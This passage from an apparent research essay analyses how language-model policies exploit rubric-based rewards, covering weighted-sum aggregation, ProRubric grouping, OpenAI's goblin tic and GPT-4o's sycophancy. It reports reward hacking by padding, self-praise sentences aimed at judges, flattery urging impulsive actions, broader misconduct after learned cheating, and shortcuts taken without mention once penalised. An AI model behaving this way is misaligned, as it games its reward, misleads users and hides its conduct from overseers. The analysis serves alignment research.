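Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting is the cause. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check for errors or things to avoid carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither class. This imbalance is understandable, since a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

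During training, the share of "include" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which a policy can meet by adding the same paragraph to every answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more "include" criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the extra errors probably come from making more claims. A criterion that penalised a high error rate might therefore do little to stop them.

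Mahmoud and colleagues also evaluated this policy on HealthBench prompts, where the reversal was weaker and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which "avoid" criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. That balance could explain why rubric-based judges favored the trained policy less, but not why rubric-free ratings dropped less, because the rubric-free judges never saw the HealthBench rubrics and the policy never trained on them. A likelier explanation is that the policy padded its answers less on these prompts, where they grew 1.7 times longer instead of nearly three times.

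Rubric-free judges aren't ground truth either. Their instructions named all five dimensions and required them to count false claims and to score an answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions are reasonable, but they favour the base model's shorter answers. They also left the experiment with no way to detect a feature that nobody could name. Most of the training weight didn't cover the policy's extra length and errors, but anyone could have put those into words.

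Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once per setting, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) partly replicates their work. It uses the same base model, RubricHub data and rubric-free instructions. The training judge is different, and there is one evaluation judge, GPT-5.4, instead of three. Their policy beat the base model in only 3.1% of medical comparisons and 38.6% of science comparisons. The science result is close to the 37.6% that Mahmoud and colleagues found with their strong judge.

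One medical answer in *Eat Your Precision* shows that the policy had learned to repeat itself. A user asked whether allergies can cause coughing. The policy answered, wished the user well and signed off, then started again with "Additional Note", signed off again, and continued with "Detailed Information" and more medication guidance, repeating much of the same content each time. Repetition gives the judge more chances to find something that meets a criterion, and it doesn't lower the score unless some criterion penalizes it.

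### The argument from compensation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal but argues that the main fault is adding up the criteria. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics using the usual weighted sum, with three random seeds, and evaluated the policies with two measures.

Training raised the rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The rubric score is the score on HealthBench criteria written for each case, which are similar in kind to the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

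In one test case, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One required appropriate urgency without a long-winded referral, and the other required the answer to ask for missing details or give advice for the likely scenarios.

The argument is about prices. Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy meets criterion i, and wᵢ the criterion's weight. Under a weighted sum:

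expected reward = ( w₁p₁ + … + w_m p_m ) / ( w₁ + … + w_m )

Raising any pᵢ by a given amount increases the reward in proportion to wᵢ, however hard that is to do. A correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water might have the same weight, but a small model can easily produce the reminder and can't reliably do the clinical reasoning the decision requires. The model will therefore tend to learn the reminders first, and the points they earn can make up for a wrong decision.

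Suppose instead that criteria form groups, and an answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the criteria are independent, the expected credit is the group's weight times the product of the probabilities of meeting each criterion. Take a group of three criteria, each with weight 1. The policy meets the hard one 30% of the time and each of the two easy ones 90% of the time. Raising the hard criterion's probability by 10 points adds 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243 to the expected credit, while doing the same for an easy one adds 3 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.081. If the criteria were scored separately and summed, either change would add 0.1. With grouping, improving the hard criterion adds three times as much credit as improving an easy one, because the hard criterion is usually the one the answer fails to meet.

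The researchers checked these incentives before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unwarranted high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
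| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paper's proposed method, ProRubric, uses a language model before training to sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions, and rewrite each group as a paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause naming something that makes an answer fail the whole dimension. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the method turned 32 criteria into four dimensions: recognising an emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the medical examination, and communicating clearly. An answer failed the second dimension if, for instance, it offered only harmless explanations.

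ProRubric's failure clauses can name behaviour that the original criteria left out, so ProRubric repairs omissions as well as changing how criteria combine. Grouping the criteria with their wording unchanged is a cleaner test of compensation. In the table, grouping removes the reward for naming an item but does not increase the reward for the key recommendation. Deleting that recommendation still changes the reward less than paraphrasing the answer does.

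### What restored appropriateness and what did not

The following table gives averages over three runs for each trained policy. Lengths are in characters, and all the variants use the medical prompts.

| Reward | Rubric score | Appropriateness | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
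| Sum, with critical criteria at triple weight | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a strong drift penalty (β = 0.04) | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |
| Sum, plus one appropriateness criterion | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, plus the appropriateness criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

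Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, or about a third. The gain varied a lot between runs, but the lowest-scoring grouped run (31.9) beat the highest-scoring run with a sum (28.4). With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5 under the sum, and grouping again recovered about a third of the loss.

Halving the length limit shortened the average answer by 42% but raised appropriateness by only about a point. ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones and much more appropriate, so length alone doesn't determine the score. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the control doesn't show that padding is harmless.

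Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either. This somewhat weakens the argument that the policy neglected them because they earned too little reward, since tripling their weight should then have had some effect. The researchers would reply that the other criteria still earned points individually. The policy may also have been unable to meet the critical criteria much more often, whatever their weight.

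Having the judge give one overall rating for all the criteria did about as well as ProRubric. But the judge, as in Gunjal and colleagues' strongest variant, could also consider things no criterion mentions, such as rambling, so the result is harder to attribute to aggregation.

Under the weighted sum, scores fell with every evaluation judge, but by different amounts: 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 (from 33.7 to 14.4) with GPT-5.6-luna, and 8.2 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. GPT-5.6-luna also scored plain grouping slightly higher than ProRubric, 22.4 against 20.3, so the advantage of rewriting the criteria and adding failure clauses depends on the judge.

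The researchers also compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with physicians, using a balanced F1 score with a maximum of 1. Its overall score was 0.62, close to the 0.65 that the average physician scored when compared with colleagues. On criteria about how complex a response should be, it scored only 0.45, against 0.57 for the average physician. That weakness matters because the trained policies' answers differ most from the untrained model's in how much they contain.

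### Domains with little or no loss

The researchers also trained policies on science, dialogue and writing prompts. To compare domains, they used a different measure of appropriateness, scoring answers to 200 prompts per domain on four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids needless material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. In a separate test, two judges compared answers from the untrained and trained models without seeing a rubric. The percentages below exclude ties and cases where a judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places.

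| Domain | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% | +1.3 | +18.9 |

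All four rewards were weighted sums, so a weighted sum alone is not enough to cause a collapse. The policy trained on dialogue showed a modest loss, but both judges still preferred it. The policy trained on writing clearly improved.

The researchers attribute part of this pattern to how easily each rubric gives credit. Medical criteria often reward naming something, while science criteria usually require a derivation. In science, 195 of the 300 edits that only named an item left the reward unchanged.

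Writing doesn't fit this explanation well. The writing reward gave more credit for unrequested material than the science reward did, yet writing improved, and the researchers leave this as an open question. The untrained model scored lowest on appropriateness in writing, at 38.9 compared with 45.6 to 52.2 elsewhere, so adding material may have improved its responses there. Breadth can be useful in science too. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards coverage of the literature, the policy trained with a sum scored 62.9, compared with 61.1 for ProRubric's.

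The judges disagreed about science, which is a good reason not to treat a rubric-free preference as the truth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 science comparisons, but scored it lower on the four general criteria, mostly for needless material. When comparing whole answers, it evidently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna did not.

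Grouping the criteria also worked better in dialogue than in science. In dialogue, one run that grouped the criteria in their original wording recovered the entire loss. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, as did giving one overall rating and rewriting the criteria one by one, while ProRubric recovered an average of 7.5. How the criteria combine may account for most of the loss in dialogue, but in science their wording seems to matter too.

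### How much each route contributes

Compensation can explain why a policy fails to learn a vital criterion, but it less easily explains why the policy gets worse at something it could already do. Under a weighted sum, an answer that gives the right advice and meets the easy criteria always scores higher than one that meets only the easy criteria. For appropriateness to fall below the untrained model's level, the added material must do some harm that no criterion penalises, such as burying the advice, or the policy must drift away from behaviour that earns little reward. Much of the compensation in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore depends on an omission from the criteria, none of which, as the paper notes, forbade burying the decision.

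The repairs support the same conclusion. One criterion added to the sum, requiring answers to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.9 from grouping. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of ProRubric because it resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so using it partly trains the policy for the test. ProRubric and the extra criterion together recovered 17.1 of the 28.1 points lost, leaving the policy 11 points below the untrained model.

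Adding a missing criterion to a rubric isn't always enough. Ryu and colleagues added two criteria to their medical rubrics, one requiring every part of an answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct, but the policy's win rate against the base model rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. It reached 68.0% when they scored each sentence for necessity and correctness and combined that score with the rubric score so that neither could make up for the other.

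The added criteria did much less than the appropriateness criterion, possibly because they carried less weight. The appropriateness criterion accounted for between a sixth and a third of the total. The added criteria may also have been too strict. If a long answer almost always breaks a rule about "every part", a policy earns nothing by making the answer slightly shorter.

Grouping doesn't fully isolate the effect of aggregation, either. The judge reads the group and gives one verdict, rather than marking each criterion and leaving code to check whether all of them hold. Grouping therefore turns simple criteria into compound ones, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often give credit for compound criteria when an answer meets only part of them. Grouping could have worked better with a more careful judge, or helped for reasons other than the combining rule.

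The routes also interact in an ordinary weighted sum, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show. They derive how much a criterion really counts:

effective weight = stated weight × (judge's average score when the criterion is met − its average score when it is not)

Suppose a judge credits an easily checked criterion in 95% of answers that meet it and 5% of those that don't, but credits a subtle one in 90% of answers that meet it and 60% of those that don't. If both have the same stated weight, meeting the easy criterion raises the expected score three times as much as meeting the subtle one (0.90 against 0.30 of that weight). A policy therefore loses less reward by skipping a criterion the judge has trouble detecting, even if that criterion is vital.

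Fan and colleagues tried to correct for this by using the true labels to rescale every criterion to the same effective weight. On one dataset, a small judge, Mistral-7B, then ranked 70.3% of answer sets entirely correctly, down from 75.3%. Rescaling amplifies the noise in the scores of criteria that the judge can barely distinguish.

Other researchers have also criticised plain sums. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) objects that they ignore dependencies between criteria, and Yu and colleagues set the reward to zero when an answer clearly fails an essential criterion. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed only how they were combined, and found no consistent improvement. That study evaluated rubrics and didn't train a policy with each rule, so it doesn't contradict the medical result. A combining rule could make little difference to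 the scoring of existing answers and still matter in training, where the policy can learn to exploit it.

Judge error probably accounts for some of the loss in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* too. The researchers changed the evaluation judge but used the same training judge, Doubao-mini, in every run. On the untrained model's answers, a judge from Doubao-mini's family passed 27.5% of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected. After training with the weighted sum, it passed between 44% and 46%. We would expect this increase if the policy had learned to satisfy that family of judges in particular.

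Mahmoud and colleagues replaced a weak training judge with a strong one. With the weak judge, the medical policy's overall rating from rubric-free judges fell by 2.26 points, and with the strong judge it fell by about 1. In science, the decline shrank from 1.65 points to 0.31. In these runs, changing the judge more than halved the decline in both fields, even though the criteria and how they were combined stayed the same.

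## Traits of released models that no attribute list named

The experiments on rubrics used small policies and public criteria. Companies train released models on several rewards at once and rarely publish those rewards, so outsiders usually learn what a policy exploited only after people notice a strange habit and the company explains it. A few such habits have since been documented. For each one, it helps to ask whether the trait was on the list in use, whether developers could have named it in advance, which part of the reward reinforced it, and how people found it.

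### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which the company first saw clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't publish how common either word was beforehand, so both may still have been very rare, and the company wasn't greatly alarmed at the time.

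The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and this time OpenAI looked at where the word "goblin" was appearing. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which placed a system prompt (a standing instruction) before the conversation. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality described a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

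A prompt that asks for whimsy will produce some goblins even without a fault in training, but the rate of goblins seemed to rise from one release to the next. OpenAI therefore suspected the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers with those words.

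This is a good lead, but the statistic is weak evidence. OpenAI didn't report the number of datasets or the size of the bonus. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, and with 21 independent datasets, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The reward didn't favour the creatures in almost a quarter of the datasets.

### A reward with a name

The goblins are only partly a case of a policy exploiting something nobody had named. OpenAI built the reward to encourage a playful, nerdy style, and calling a software bug a little goblin is playful. The habit was therefore rewarded under an attribute OpenAI had chosen, although nobody had listed "mentions goblins" itself.

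The published figures fit two explanations. The reward may have measured playfulness correctly, in which case goblin answers were more playful and the policy settled on one easy way to be so. Or the reward may have scored creature words higher than their playfulness deserved, much as a "correctness" score can end up rewarding length. OpenAI's comparison can't distinguish between these, because answers with goblins probably differ from answers without them in other ways. Changing "a little goblin in the code" to "a little glitch in the code", while leaving the other jokes alone, could show how much of the bonus depends on the creature word. OpenAI writes that it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", which leans towards the second explanation, but it reports no test of this kind.

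If the first account is right, scoring playfulness more accurately would not have helped. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The metaphor grated because it kept appearing in one answer after another. A reward that scores one response at a time can't detect repetition across conversations. A developer could add "avoids overused metaphors" to the list, but a judge reading one answer wouldn't know which metaphors the policy was overusing.

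Whether anyone could have named the trait in advance therefore depends on how specific the name has to be. A developer could have guessed that a reward for a distinctive style would produce a catchphrase. I doubt anyone would have guessed goblins, and the tic didn't stop at one word anyway. Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the same role. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

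### How the goblins left the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared in responses without the prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked samples with and without the prompt throughout training. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both sets. For example, if the rate with the prompt had gone from 1% to 5%, a rate of 0.01% without it would have gone to about 0.05%.

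The formula for the best policy doesn't predict this spread, since a bonus given only under the Nerdy prompt should not change behaviour under other prompts. But real policies use the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others. Someone auditing the reward on ordinary prompts could have found nothing wrong even as "goblin" became more common in the responses. OpenAI published no comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so its evidence for transfer is that the word's rates with and without the Nerdy prompt rose together.

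Fine-tuning probably strengthened the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own answers in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain the tic.
3. The policy produces the tic more often during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as fine-tuning examples.
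5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the tic.

A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 fell. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy excluded. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so it may also have been trained with the same reward, which makes it hard to say how much of the habit came from the fine-tuning examples.

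OpenAI removed the reward signal from later training and filtered out training data containing creature words. It also added an instruction to GPT-5.5 in Codex, where employees had noticed the goblins immediately. The Decoder's news report *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The trait therefore ended up on a written list about five months after OpenAI first measured it.

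Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used goblins to study this kind of spread under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on answers that always included the word. Each run used one of 15 system prompts, and the researchers then counted goblins under the other prompts. They repeated this with three more habits (short reasoning, sycophancy and reward hacking), for 120 trained models in all. Their measure is:

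narrowness = (rate of the habit under the training prompt) − (its average rate under other prompts)

The goblin habit spread widely to other prompts when it was learned under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly stayed confined to the training prompt when it was learned under some others. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's default persona, the character it adopts without special instructions, which they say influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from the default. Habits learned under more distant prompts tended to spread less. The correlation between a prompt's distance and how narrowly the habit stayed confined averaged 0.72 in the Qwen model and 0.59 in the Llama model.

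To find where in the input the habit depended on training, they also restored the untrained model's internal activations at the system prompt, which substantially weakened narrow goblin habits. In the "helpful assistant" model, the habit depended instead on the markers that open the model's turn, which are the same for every prompt.

By this account, a habit learned under a strong persona like Nerdy should appear mostly under that persona. The 78-fold difference between Nerdy and the rest of ChatGPT partly supports this. In Zhao and colleagues' runs with a playful system prompt, narrowness was 61.9 percentage points, so goblins could still appear in up to 38% of answers under other prompts. A large gap in absolute rates is also compatible with the equal relative growth OpenAI saw.

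Earlier training also affected narrowness. If a model had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, training it again under another prompt gave a narrowness of only 4.8 points, down from 63.5. This is expected, since the model already mentioned goblins by default, but the same may have been true of GPT-5.5 after fine-tuning on goblin-filled examples. Training unrelated to goblins could also widen the spread. After Zhao and colleagues taught a model to respond under the playful prompt as it would with no prompt, narrowness fell from 61.9 to 51.3 points for goblins and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy. All of these models learned from examples, so the results are evidence about how a habit spreads, not how a reward first selects it.

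### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

The next trait, sycophancy, already had a name. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and started restoring the previous version the next day.

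OpenAI's account partly discloses a commercial attribute list, which is rare. The company's reward signals took into account whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the list included the trait indirectly, as one of many things that a check against the Model Spec should penalise. Researchers had also named sycophancy well before the update, as Sharma and colleagues did in 2023.

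The update changed the mix of rewards by adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in weights can make training favor flattery, even if both signals score answers exactly as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.2 and the thumbs signal raises it by 0.6. Flattery then lowers the combined score by 0.04 if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but raises it by 0.04 if they are 0.7 and 0.3.

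User approval is thus the part of the reward most likely to have encouraged the sycophancy. OpenAI writes more cautiously that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and it published no run with that signal removed. If user approval was responsible, the case resembles the goblins in one respect: "users like it" was on the list, and users often like flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the episode, similarly concedes that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

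OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that might have caught the problem, and the results of its general behaviour tests looked good. In an A/B test, a small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. These A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things. The update had trained the model on the same kind of clicks, so a good result was to be expected and was weak evidence that the model had improved.

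Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company launched the update because the numbers were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It had already named sycophancy and had a rule against it, but it didn't measure the trait and perhaps didn't give the rule enough weight. A longer list of attributes would therefore not obviously have prevented the mistake.

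### Overused words

Verbal habits such as "delve" are better candidates for traits that nobody listed. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared the base version of a small model, Llama 3.2-3B, with the instruct version, which had also learned from human preferences. Both versions continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts published in 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the instruct version's, while "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used 813 of those more often than the scientists had in the real second halves.

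The largest percentages are based on very few occurrences, since a rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two in a text of this length. "Radar" ranks high only because some of the abstracts were about radar. The general pattern still looks solid, but its cause is less certain because the instruct version had also gone through instruction tuning and safety training. However, Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that either inflates particular words.

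Juzek and Ward tested whether human preferences could be responsible by imitating the task that paid raters do. They had the instruct model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, then picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained many of the suspect words and the other few. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding careless ones. Participants preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

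I think the evidence for this preference is too weak to call it significant, as Juzek and Ward do. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated many pairs and each pair got more than 100 ratings. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs, but it gets its significant result by comparing 52.4% with zero instead of with 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which could easily be chance.

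The best-known words fit the explanation badly. Juzek and Ward removed 21 of them from the experiment, including "delve", because of the backlash against AI vocabulary. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", which had the largest increase, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. In the researchers' earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), 201 participants in India also tended to dislike texts with "delve". Raters who worked before these words became notorious may have felt differently, but companies have kept most of their feedback data private.

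A preference this slight could still matter in training. By the Bradley-Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10. With a drift penalty of β = 0.05, that gap would multiply the odds of the wordier text about sevenfold. A developer couldn't expect to find such a preference by asking raters for their reasons, and no list of qualities like correctness and helpfulness would include it.

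Comparisons across many models suggest that one company's raters can't fully explain these traits. *Antislop* (2025) ranked the words that each of 67 models overuses relative to human text, and "flickered" was in the top 120 for all but one of them. Separate developers could have hired raters with similar tastes, but shared pretraining data or training on other models' output could also produce this overlap. Overuse also extends across languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites Juzek's comparison of GPT-4.1 with human news text, in which the model overused a verb meaning roughly "emphasise" in 24 of 34 languages. A preference learned mostly from English data and then translated would produce this pattern.

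*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that if preference training can inflate a word, it can also inflate a construction such as "not X but Y", though it acknowledges that this is an inference and that it did not compare base and preference-trained models. *Not X, but When* (2026) offers some evidence from a Mandarin version of the pattern. Commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in human text. Twelve open checkpoints, two of them preference-trained, all stayed at or below 1.41, so preference training alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce the commercial rates. The open models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so size could explain part of the difference, as could anything in the commercial companies' unpublished training recipes.

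### Misconduct that no reward asked for

Some part of the reward favoured goblins, sycophancy and perhaps "delve". But in November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that had learned to cheat on training tasks went on to misbehave more broadly, in ways those tasks had never rewarded. Zhao and colleagues cite the same work as finding that reward hacking learned under one system prompt could persist under prompts that explicitly prohibited it.

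This is a harder problem for attribute lists than the goblin habit, which reached new prompts in recognisable form. Here, training rewarded one behaviour and the model acquired others. Suppose a list explained every reward given in training, with no residual. "Passes the tests" would explain the reward that cheating earned, but the wider misconduct would not appear in that explanation because it was never rewarded. Developers could easily have named the misconduct, since safety and honesty are on most lists, but naming it would have explained none of the reward.

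Training may have rewarded the underlying trait. A model that cheats successfully may learn something general, such as doing whatever raises its score, and later misconduct could be the same tendency in a new setting. This seems plausible where misbehaving would help the model score well, but it is a poorer explanation where there is no score to gain. Tests in both settings are needed to determine how much of the misconduct spread without reward.

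Telling a model to stop a trained habit may not be enough. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt. A prompt that told it to refuse then cut acceptance from 100% to 26.2%, but the untrained model had accepted none. A change to training worked better against reward hacking. They added a penalty, based on KL divergence, for altering a chosen reference persona. In their reinforcement-learning runs, this reduced hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the models kept their accuracy gains. The penalty adds no attribute to the reward, so it might limit spread even when nobody knows which habit will spread.

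### Which traits come to light

People found these traits partly because they were easy to notice. "Goblin" is a funny word and easy to count, and OpenAI's first check included it only because a researcher had happened to see it a few times. People might never complain about a model that softened bad news slightly too often or slightly favored one brand of software.

Serious problems can also go unnoticed before release. In an assessment prompted by cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment so severe. It found no single root cause, although the biased reasoning it studied had become less common across its production models over time. Training can also remove the evidence that would reveal a trait. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small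 run outside any production model in which penalising openly discussed shortcuts raised the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The known cases are also skewed by what gets published. When a policy overdoes something developers already measure, such as length, they can correct it before release, and nobody writes about it publicly. Published cases will therefore tend to involve traits that developers weren't measuring, so they can't be used to estimate how often policies exploit unnamed features.

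Outsiders can't check most of the lists either. OpenAI's description of its reward signals for GPT-4o gives five examples followed by "and so on", and no weights. So the entries below for which list was in use are partly guesses, especially for overused words.

| Trait | On the list in use? | Nameable in advance? | What probably paid for it | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Only as part of playfulness | A catchphrase, yes; goblins, hardly | The Nerdy personality reward | A few chance sightings, then word counts and a reward audit |
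| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Indirectly, through the Model Spec | Yes, and researchers had named it | User approval, with less influence for the primary signal | Early usage and user feedback after launch |
| Overused words | Probably not | Only as a general risk | Possibly a slight preference among raters | Readers noticed, then researchers counted |
| Misconduct after learned cheating | Usually, under safety or honesty | Yes | Nothing directly; the reward paid for cheating | Researchers tested for it |

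## Whether adding newly found attributes closes the gap

An attribute list doesn't have to be complete when training starts if developers can add to it later, as OpenAI did when it banned talk of goblins. Defenders of lists can accept that every list is incomplete and still expect the gap to close, provided that people notice each exploit, adding it to the list stops it, and the policy doesn't replace it with another.

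### Criteria written after a hack

Self-praise is a good test case because several teams have observed it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) credits *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang et al., 2025) with identifying it. Policies trained on rubrics began to include sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the judge to rate the advice as relevant.

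He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, saw much the same thing at Meta while training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The policy wrote remarks such as "all instructions are followed" into its answers. The researchers responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. The response had to be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and it had to be complete, with no cut-off final sentence. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that artifacts and overlong answers appeared when they removed the criteria, but they did not count how often the artifacts occurred. Their benchmark score rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, but that gain came from the whole method, which also included a judge fine-tuned on human verdicts.

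The combining rule probably helped too. A response earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so one self-congratulating sentence could reduce the reward to 0. A weighted sum would have deducted only that criterion's share. This may be why the two criteria that Ryu and colleagues added to a weighted sum did so little to reduce padding. *AdvancedIF* also tried rewarding the fraction of criteria met, which gave a lower benchmark score of 53.6%.

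Self-praise has since reappeared in *OPD Before RL* (2026), where a policy increasingly claimed to satisfy its rubric even when its response lacked the derivation or explanation the user wanted. By step 600, all eight responses to a prompt got full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between them. To measure the effect of the claims, the researchers regraded responses with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion. Researchers had by then known about this hack for a year and had published a fix, but adding the fix to one team's rubrics does not protect other teams' rubrics.

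### Criteria that change during training

Rezaei and colleagues automated the process of adding criteria. At each training step, their method does the following:

1. It samples eight responses per prompt from the current policy and eight from a control, which is either the starting policy or the policy from the previous step.
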